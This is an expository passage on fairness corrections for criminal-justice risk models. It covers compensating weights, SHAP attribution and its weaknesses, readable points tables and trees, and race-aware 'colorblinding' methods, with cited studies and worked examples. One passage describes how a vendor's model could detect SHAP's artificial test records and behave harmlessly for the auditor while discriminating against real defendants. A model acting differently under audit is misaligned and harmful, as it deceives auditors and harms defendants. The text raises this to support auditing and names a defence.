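The third step follows from the second. If the risk estimates are good, labelling the riskiest people in each group as high-risk equalizes the groups' high-risk shares with the least loss of accuracy. Separate cutoffs do this, but a model without race relies on a guess about race, so it labels other people high-risk in place of some of the riskiest.

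In their first experiment, Lipton and colleagues simulated hiring records for 2,000 people. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and women averaged 5 years of experience while men averaged 11. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. When Lipton and colleagues applied Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit, the model nearly equalized the hiring rates for men and women by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience, whom the past employers would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

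The second experiment is more relevant to risk tools, since no county would include hair length in one. It used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Reviewers had accepted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the accepted women to rejections. The remaining features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the correction mainly helped men whose applications resembled those of women and hurt women whose applications resembled those of men.

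*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that a correction like this can favour applicants in machine learning less than those in human-computer interaction, because more women have historically chosen that field. That could steer women towards subjects where they are already well represented.

Neither experiment used criminal records, and the bias in the admissions data was artificial. Lipton and colleagues prefer to use the protected attribute openly, but a US court tool that did this with race would face strict scrutiny, so the law may favour the less visible version of the correction.

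### Evidence that training uses irrelevant features

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) tested the mechanism directly. In one simulation, the outcome depended on a single useful feature, which had a correlation of 0.5 with the protected attribute. A second feature had no effect on the outcome. As the researchers strengthened the second feature's link to the protected attribute, Agarwal and colleagues' repeated-fitting method gave that feature increasing influence. The model used the irrelevant feature as an offset so that it could keep using the useful one, which improved accuracy within the fairness limit.

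They also ran 30 trials on COMPAS data, after removing 500 Black defendants with no recidivism to make the bias more visible. The same method distorted the influence of at least one of age and prior arrests, the two features most correlated with race, and it was significantly less accurate. Because the data were altered, the size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen in an ordinary county.

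An uncorrected model can also have misleading weights. If race directly affected the recorded outcome, for instance through discriminatory arrests, leaving race out of training shifts part of its effect onto correlated features. Debiasing during training adds another source of distortion to any already present.

Zhang and colleagues included the protected attribute as an input in a simulation, and the same offset is visible in the model's weights. The weight on the other feature fell only from 0.7 to 0.6, so nearly all of the correction came from reversing the sign of the weight on the protected attribute.

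A gap between groups can arise through several causal routes, such as a direct effect of race and an indirect effect through prior arrests. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) proves that forcing the total gap to zero in training is almost never enough to remove the effect through each separate route. In the jail example, the total is zero because the +0.6 effect through arrests cancels the −0.6 effect through the jail.

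### Six of the ten most important features

Wadsworth and colleagues compared feature importance in their two networks. The uncorrected network depended mostly on charge degree, age and prior arrests. The adversarial network relied more on six of the ten most important features, which the researchers took as a sign that it used "more holistic information".

The count itself is weak evidence. If the correction had moved each feature's importance up or down at random, six or more of the ten would have risen about 38% of the time.

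Their reading could still be right. Criminal records contain overlapping information, so a network might rely less on prior arrests and more on other features that predict rearrest and vary less by race. But an ordinary network can already use anything that improves prediction, and the correction slightly lowered AUC, so the extra reliance on other features added no net predictive information. Some of those features may have served as proxies to compensate for the correction, as with the older jail.

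A developer could find out by shuffling one feature at a time among the people in the test set, then measuring the finished network's AUC and racial gap again. If AUC drops, the feature was helping to predict. If AUC holds steady or rises while the gap widens, the feature was mainly offsetting others. In the jail example, shuffling *z* would restore the gap of 0.6 and improve the ranking. Correlated features can stand in for one another, so the developer should also shuffle them in groups and repeat the test on several training runs.

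*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) reports that a statistical parity constraint spread influence over more features, much as Wadsworth and colleagues describe, and occasionally turned a feature's contribution negative. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports that its fairness-oriented models could exaggerate the effect of certain variables in COMPAS data.

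### What feature attribution adds and hides

Anyone who sees the weight of −1.5 in a logistic model can question it, but a neural network has no single weight that gives a feature's effect. Wadsworth and colleagues' predictor has 65,536 connections between its two hidden layers alone, and each feature's effect depends on all the others. Even if the inputs are kept as recorded, an agency has to use feature attribution to explain each score.

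SHAP, the most common method, adds the person's features to the calculation in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. For a linear rule the result is simple: the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. That average comes from a comparison group, usually called the background data, and the choice of group can change the stated reasons. These are the contributions to log odds for the defendant with four prior arrests who scored 43%:

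| Background data | Four prior arrests | Not booked at the older jail |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Group A only | 0 | +0.9 |
| Group B only | +0.6 | +0.3 |

All three rows describe the same score correctly. The main reason for the score is the jail when this person is compared with everyone, and the arrests when the comparison is with group B. A report based on the first row would present an irrelevant fact as the largest factor raising this person's risk. The explanation also depends on how a feature is recorded, as the title of *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) states, so recording age in bands instead of years could change the reasons.

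A low attribution to the protected attribute does little to show that a model is fair. In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) retrained an income model to suppress the influence of sex. The attribution to sex fell to zero, but the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of predictions, and the gap between men and women only shrank from 19.3 percentage points to 18.4. The retrained model was using marital status and relationship as proxies for sex.

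Chatzistamatis and colleagues nevertheless treat a negligible attribution to gender as support for their corrected recidivism network. They report attributions only for the corrected model, so gender's attribution may have been negligible before the correction too. The features with the largest attributions in their chart, such as whether a prisoner had reduced the sentence through work, appear only in the Bulgarian data and may also differ by gender. They conclude that age, criminal history and offence characteristics are the main drivers in all three countries, which does not match the chart.

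A vendor could also deceive an auditor on purpose. Common versions of SHAP test a model on artificial records that mix one person's values with another's. Software that detects such records could apply a harmless rule to them and a discriminatory rule to real defendants. Grabowicz and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on SHAP could fool their method.

Cohort Shapley avoids artificial records by comparing each person only with real people who share some of their characteristics. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) explains that the method needs the predictions but not the model, and that it can measure the role of race even when race is not an input. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) applied it to COMPAS and found a stronger disadvantage for Black defendants when it considered only people who did not reoffend. The method cannot account for variables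 missing from the data, and another combination of features may explain a result equally well.

Begley and colleagues instead attribute the gap itself to the features, so that the contributions add up to the whole gap. A vendor can shift contributions from one feature to another but cannot shrink the total without shrinking the gap. When they used an adversary to correct the income model, the contributions of marital status and several other features remained, but those of sex and relationship offset them almost exactly, so a report of only the total would not have shown them.

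Comparisons of models before and after debiasing have mostly looked at how features rank in importance. Anderson and Visweswaran found that these rankings were highly stable for logistic regression, but they ranked features by the average size of their contributions and ignored the sign, so a feature that went from raising risk to lowering it by the same amount would keep its place. The rankings also changed more for some groups than for others. In the COMPAS random forest, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.72 for Black defendants and 0.87 for everyone else, so a single list of reason codes might suit one group better than the other.

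*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) adjusted an income model's predictions to equalize error rates and found that feature contributions then differed less between men and women. But explanations can also become more equal without any improvement in the predictions. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a method that modifies the data to make importance scores more alike across groups without retraining the model.

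### When an odd weight may be justified

The objection assumes that recorded rearrest is the right thing to predict. Suppose *z* instead marks a neighbourhood that police patrol twice as heavily as others. Someone with four recorded arrests there may have offended less than someone with four elsewhere, and rearrest records there are inflated in the same way. A negative weight on *z* would then make the score a worse estimate of rearrest but possibly a better estimate of reoffending. The agency could also explain the weight: "Your arrests count for less because police make more arrests in your area for the same conduct."

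*Reranking individuals* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It shows that corrections change the order of people within each group, even when AUC stays about the same, and that these changes usually go unnoticed. If the labels contain no bias within groups, it recommends preprocessing or in-training debiasing only where the method improves each group's ranking. If they do, a new order may be desirable even when it looks less accurate.

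This reply depends on evidence about policing, which training does not provide. A fairness penalty rewards a weight on the patrolled neighbourhood and a weight on the older jail in the same way, so the developer has to show which of the two a feature resembles.

### Checks for compensating weights

The simplest safeguard is to drop features that do not improve the uncorrected model's predictions on new data, before adding any fairness penalty. That would remove *z* and force the correction to act on prior arrests, where everyone can see the tradeoff. Training could still misuse a feature that does predict rearrest. If group A is four years younger on average, a weight of +0.15 per year of age would cancel the 0.6 gap from arrests, and the model would treat older people as riskier.

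To rule that out, the developer can require each weight to keep a sensible direction, so that prior arrests can only raise the score and age can only lower it, and leave out any feature with no defensible direction. The weights can still become far too large or too small, so the developer could also limit how far each one may move from its uncorrected value. With *z* removed and a limit of half, the gap in the example falls only from 0.6 to 0.3. An agency that wants full parity would have to openly defend a larger change.

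Publishing both sets of weights lets readers see these choices. In the jail example, any defence expert would notice a change from 0 to −1.5 on *z*. For a network, Begley and colleagues train the correction as a separate term added to an existing model, so the agency can show every score with and without the correction and attribute both the original score and the correction to the features. They report no loss of performance. Their COMPAS results support this for Agarwal and colleagues' method, but with adversarial training the two-part version was about one percentage point less accurate at the same parity gap.

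Grabowicz and colleagues propose preventing compensation altogether. They first train a model that includes race, then average its predictions over the racial mix of the population, so a person's own race has no effect. The other features keep roughly the influence they had when race was in the model, instead of absorbing its effect. The drawback is less parity, since their method left larger gaps than most of the other corrections they tested. In the jail example, race adds nothing once prior arrests are known, so their method would leave the whole gap of 0.6 in place.

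### How much of this applies to preprocessing

Preprocessing avoids compensating weights if it makes the features jointly independent of race, because the model then has no racial gap to offset. Ordinary training would give an adjusted *z* a weight of about zero. The adjusted values are distorted instead, and a published table of the adjustments can show this distortion.

Reweighing leaves the features as recorded, so it lacks this advantage. It equalizes the groups' rearrest rates, but group A still has more prior arrests, so in the weighted data its members are rearrested *less* often than group B members with the same number of prior arrests. A model without race can learn that pattern through *z* and give *z* a negative weight. The misleading explanation can therefore arise without a fairness penalty or an adversary.

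The problems with attribution apply to any preprocessing method that feeds a complex model. Johndrow and Lum trained a random forest on their adjusted features, so an agency using that model would need SHAP or something similar to explain a score. The explanation would divide the score among adjusted values that are not in the defendant's file, and it would still depend on the choice of background data.

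## Corrected models that people can read directly

An agency does not need feature attribution if its whole rule is short enough to read, and such a rule can still correct for race. A developer can build one by preprocessing the data and translating the fitted rule back into recorded values, by searching for a small rule that stays within a fairness limit, or by using race to set the weights and then giving everyone the same value for race at scoring. These methods differ in whether the agency must know a person's race and in how much of the racial gap they leave.

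### Translating a fitted tree back into recorded values

*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* starts from Johndrow and Lum's adjustment. The researchers fit a policy tree, a small decision tree that assigns people to programmes. Its questions concern a person's percentile within their own group, such as whether they are above the 70th percentile for prior arrests. Nobody can answer that from a file alone, so the researchers convert each cutoff:

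1. Take a cutoff from the tree, such as the 33rd percentile.
2. Find a member of the group at exactly that percentile and use that person's recorded value.
3. If there is nobody there, interpolate between the nearest people on either side. If the 32nd percentile has a value of 1.5 and the 35th has a value of 3, the cutoff becomes 2.
4. Repeat for every group and every cutoff in the tree.

The result is a separate tree for each group. If no two people share a value, the translated trees make the same decisions as the original.

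Arrest counts need another step because many people share each value. In the earlier constructed table of prior arrests, 66% of group A have five or fewer arrests and 72% have six or fewer, so the 70th percentile falls among people with six. To reproduce the original split, the rule must put two thirds of them on the low-risk side and one third on the high-risk side. In group B, the cutoff falls among people with three arrests.

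| | Low risk | Decided by lot | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 5 arrests or fewer | 6 arrests (1 in 3 high risk) | 7 or more |
| Group B | 2 arrests or fewer | 3 arrests (1 in 4 high risk) | 4 or more |

This labels exactly 30% of each group high risk. Moving the cutoff to the 72nd percentile would remove the lottery, because that percentile falls between whole numbers in both groups. Real data will rarely have such a percentile, especially when a tree has several cutoffs.

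The translated rule is fully visible, including the different standard for each group. Counsel can check the recorded values against the file, but the agency must know the person's group to choose the right tree. If the groups are racial, a US court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

### The cost in Swiss unemployment data

The researchers tested this method on records of 64,262 people registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003, not on criminal justice data. The trees assigned people to training courses using age, past earnings and whether they had a degree. The protected attributes, gender and nationality, defined four groups. The outcome was estimated months of employment in the 31 months after the programme began. Cramér's V measured the association between a person's group and the assigned course.

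| Rule | Months employed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected tree, without gender or nationality | 17.882 | 0.266 |
| Corrected and translated tree | 17.884 | 0.087 |
| A computer course for everyone | 17.873 | 0 |

The correction does not appear to worsen the tree's results, but the uncorrected tree had almost no advantage to lose. It beat sending everyone on the same course by only 0.009 months, or about a quarter of a day.

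Employment in the last 12 months of the follow-up is a better test because choosing courses individually made more difference to it. The uncorrected tree gained 0.116 months over the best single course, and the corrected tree gained 0.104. The correction therefore removed about a tenth of the benefit, while reducing Cramér's V from 0.354 to 0.028.

Some people were affected much more than average. In the researchers' preferred version, which also adjusted the estimated benefit of each course, about 5% of people were in groups that lost an average of one to two months of expected employment, and another 5% were in groups that gained about as much. Both sets of people were older and had earned less than those whose expected employment did not change.

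Some disparity remains because the researchers adjusted each feature separately. They avoided Johndrow and Lum's chain because its distributions are hard to estimate without strong assumptions. A chain would also make translation harder, since the cutoff for prior arrests would depend on age as well as race. Translation can also add disparity. In the last-year results, Cramér's V was 0.008 before the researchers translated the tree and 0.028 afterwards. They attribute the increase to the random splits.

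### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Correcting readable models would be of little practical use if they predicted much worse than complex ones. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on 12 outcomes, covering six categories of crime over six months and two years. In Broward County, the AUCs of the best readable model and the best standard machine-learning model differed by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points for the two-year outcomes and by 0.2 to 2.6 points for the six-month outcomes. In Kentucky, with about 250,000 records, the two-year differences were 0.7 to 0.9 points.

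These figures are for the best readable model on each outcome, which was usually not a short points table. Two methods that give each feature its own chart generally did best in Broward. A model built with one of these methods on Kentucky data used 28 yes/no conditions based on 14 features. In Kentucky, points tables did somewhat worse than the other readable models, and the existing Public Safety Assessment slightly outperformed one of the points tables.

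The points table for any new charge within two years in Broward has three lines:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or under at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more prior misdemeanour charges | 1 |
| Any charge in the last three years | 1 |

The estimated risk is 1 / (1 + e^(2 − points)), which gives 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three. A 25-year-old with five prior misdemeanour charges, the latest of them last year, has an estimated risk of 73%. A lawyer can work out in a minute, without software, that removing one charge that belongs to someone else would not change the estimate, but removing two would lower it to 50%.

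Wang and colleagues built this table without a fairness constraint. They checked a points table and one of the chart-based models for fairness in Kentucky. Both were approximately calibrated for Black and white defendants, but calibration does not imply statistical parity.

The equivalent Kentucky table uses only prior arrests. It adds one point when a person reaches two arrests, another at three and another at five. The table is very easy to read but, like any model with a single feature, hard to correct during training.

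### Searching for a small rule within a fairness limit

A table with only a few lines and whole-number points has a limited number of possible versions, so software can search them for the most accurate one that stays within a fairness limit. The same approach works for small decision trees and for rule lists, which are ordered sets of if-then statements. When there are too many versions to check individually, exact optimisation methods can rule out large groups of them at once.

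An exact search can limit the actual gap in high-risk labels instead of a smooth approximation of it.

This invented tree has four endpoints, called leaves, and two groups of equal size:

| Leaf | Group A | Group B | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, recent charge | 35% | 20% | 60% |
| Young, no recent charge | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Older, four or more misdemeanours | 20% | 15% | 52% |
| Older, fewer misdemeanours | 25% | 45% | 25% |

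Without a correction, the tree labels a leaf high risk if more than half its members are rearrested. The leaves in the first and third rows meet that threshold, so the tree labels 55% of group A and 35% of group B high risk, a gap of 20 percentage points.

If the agency allows a gap of 5 points, the most accurate allowed way to label the four leaves, out of 16 possible ways, labels only older people with four or more misdemeanours as high risk. It flags 20% of group A and 15% of group B, and raises the share of wrong labels by 5.5 points. But it labels the leaf with the highest rearrest rate as low risk. With a limit of 4 points, the most accurate option is to label nobody as high risk, so the agency would also need to set a minimum share of people to flag.

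A real search could change the questions as well as the labels, and would probably find a better tree. Still, small models can correct a gap only in large steps, because changing one label affects everyone in that leaf. Their advantage is that anyone can see an odd result and object to it.

Points tables have the same limitation. Suppose group A is 10 percentage points more likely than group B to meet the age condition in the Broward table, 20 more likely to meet the prior misdemeanour condition and 10 more likely to have a recent charge. If each condition is worth one point, group A scores 0.4 points higher on average. If each condition can be worth zero, one or two points, there are 27 possible tables, but only seven have a gap of 0.25 points or less. Only one of those seven uses more than one condition, and it leaves out prior misdemeanours.

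The agency can disclose the whole rule and apply it without knowing a person's race. To explain the correction, it should also publish the best unconstrained table. Restricting the direction of each feature's points would guard against offsetting weights here too. Disparity can remain up to the limit in the training data, and it may be larger for new defendants.

### Holding race constant when scoring

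Yang and Dobbie aim to stop a model from using race either directly or through proxies, which is a narrower goal than statistical parity. Including race during training stops correlated features from absorbing race's predictive power.

Their *colorblinding-inputs* algorithm, based on a method by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, has two steps:

1. Fit a regression that includes race and every other feature.
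2. Score each person with the fitted weights and their own recorded features, but replace their race with the population average.

The *minorities-as-whites* algorithm fits its weights using data from white defendants only, then applies them to everyone. The two methods give features the same weights if each feature predicts the outcome equally well in both groups.

Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with 50 Black and 50 white defendants, of whom 80% and 30% respectively have a prior record. The outcome is failure to appear in court. A regression that includes race gives

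risk = 0.038 + 0.541 × prior record + 0.330 × Black

Without race, the weight on a prior record rises to 0.707. The extra 0.166 is what Yang and Dobbie call a proxy effect, because the record is partly standing in for race. Colorblinding keeps the weight of 0.541 and sets the race variable to 0.5 for everyone, which adds 0.165 to the constant. The finished rule is

risk = 0.203 + 0.541 × prior record

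| Method | No record | Prior record | White average | Black average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 4% white, 37% Black | 58% white, 91% Black | 20% | 80% |
| Race left out | 11% | 82% | 32% | 67% |
| Colorblinding inputs | 20% | 74% | 37% | 64% |
| Minorities as whites | 0% | 67% | 20% | 53% |

Leaving race out of the model produces a gap of 35 percentage points in average scores, and colorblinding narrows it to 27. The remaining 27 points come from the 50-point difference in prior records, multiplied by the weight of 0.541. Minorities-as-whites leaves a gap of 33 points.

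Yang and Dobbie consider the remaining gap acceptable and write that they know of no definition of algorithmic fairness that requires equal predictions by race, but statistical parity does require this.

The agency can use either rule without knowing a defendant's race. It can publish the weights with and without the correction, plus the race coefficient it held constant. Every input matches the file, and the weights do not need to offset one another because the method does not force the groups' averages together.

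### Results from New York City

Yang and Dobbie tested both algorithms on 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. All the defendants were Black or white men whom judges had released before trial. The models used 11 features, all correlated with race, which covered age, current charge, criminal history, past failures to appear and average income in the county of arrest.

Most of the weights changed little. With race left out, being ten years older lowered the predicted chance of missing court by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when race was included. A charge of driving under the influence lowered it by 7.2 points instead of 6.4. Fitting the model on white defendants alone changed the weights more. A property charge, for example, raised the estimated risk by 2.6 points instead of lowering it by 1.3.

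Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest scores. They report the share of released defendants who were Black, and the release rates below follow from those figures.

| Method | Black defendants released | White defendants released | Missed court, among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 41.9% | 75.3% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 45.8% | 63.1% | 8.38% |
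| Colorblinding inputs | 46.4% | 61.3% | 8.40% |
| Minorities as whites | 46.3% | 61.5% | 8.42% |

Compared with leaving race out, colorblinding reduced the gap in release rates from 17.3 percentage points to 14.8, so most of the gap remained. Yang and Dobbie estimate that citywide it would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants, a substantial benefit, with only 76 more failures to appear. When 70% of defendants were released, minorities-as-whites produced a slightly *lower* Black share of released defendants than leaving race out.

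The correction reduces accuracy only slightly, partly because the model's predictions were weak to begin with. Even with race included, the model explained only 4.5% of the variation in failure to appear. The data also exclude people whom judges detained, so the weights may be wrong for them.

Neither algorithm corrects a biased criminal record. Yang and Dobbie suggest that training on white defendants could help if their arrests reflect their behaviour more accurately. This may give a better weight for each arrest, but the rule still multiplies that weight by the number of arrests on a Black defendant's file. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, that number is too high. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this problem and know of no systematic way to correct it.

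### The legal argument for race-aware training

According to Yang and Dobbie, equal protection forbids treating people differently because of race, and their algorithms prevent this by giving the same score to two defendants who differ only in race.

Yang and Dobbie also argue that using race only in training is not the kind of racial classification that triggers strict scrutiny. Courts have not applied strict scrutiny to some official uses of race, such as the collection of census data and police descriptions of suspects. In redistricting cases, the Supreme Court has said that awareness of race alone does not trigger it. They add that their methods are meant to avoid harming a disadvantaged group, which fits the view that equal protection exists to prevent racial subordination.

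These analogies are helpful but imperfect, because a census only counts people, while race-aware training changes weights that will affect real defendants. Minorities-as-whites is probably harder to defend than colorblinding, because the developer discards records according to race and treats white defendants as the standard. Yang and Dobbie's argument, which predates *Harvard*, is strongest on scoring, because neither rule needs a defendant's race to produce a score.

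### When a shorter rule widens the gap

Cutting a model down to a few features makes it easier to read. But Lin and Booth (2026) warn in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that this can create or widen disparities if the selection favours features that carry information about group membership.

The New York figures show how this could happen. In the model without race, each feature's contribution to the gap in predicted risk between Black and white defendants is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. Past failures to appear add about 2.5 percentage points, age adds 0.8 and charges of driving under the influence add 0.6. Several other features, including prior convictions and violent charges, reduce the gap by about 1.6 points in total. The gap is about 2.4 points with all 11 features, but it would be 3.9 points if a rule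 kept only the three features that add most to it, with the same weights. Refitting would change the weights, so the 3.9-point gap is only an illustration, but it shows why a developer should measure disparity again after removing features.

Lin and Booth propose a way to build sparse models, which use few features, when nobody has recorded race. Their method has four steps:

1. Look for clusters in the features and estimate the probability that each person belongs to each one. These clusters stand in for the missing groups.
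2. Subtract from each feature the part that cluster membership predicts.
3. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the association between its predictions and the estimated clusters.
4. Use a variable-selection procedure to keep only a few features.

They report substantially lower disparities with a modest loss of accuracy on datasets that include COMPAS.

This approach avoids collecting race but makes the model harder to explain. Each feature becomes the difference between a person's actual value and the value predicted for their cluster, so it no longer matches what is in their file. The agency must also estimate each new person's cluster, which may not correspond to race at all. With one normally distributed feature and two equally common groups, the groups' averages must be about 3.3 standard deviations apart to identify a person's group correctly 95% of the time. Most criminal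 justice features are unlikely to separate racial groups that clearly, and the clusters could instead reflect age or some other difference.

When race data are available for training, a simpler approach is to compare many short rules on accuracy and racial disparity. Several often predict about equally well, and the developer can choose the one of these with the smallest disparity, without changing anyone's features or using race in scoring.
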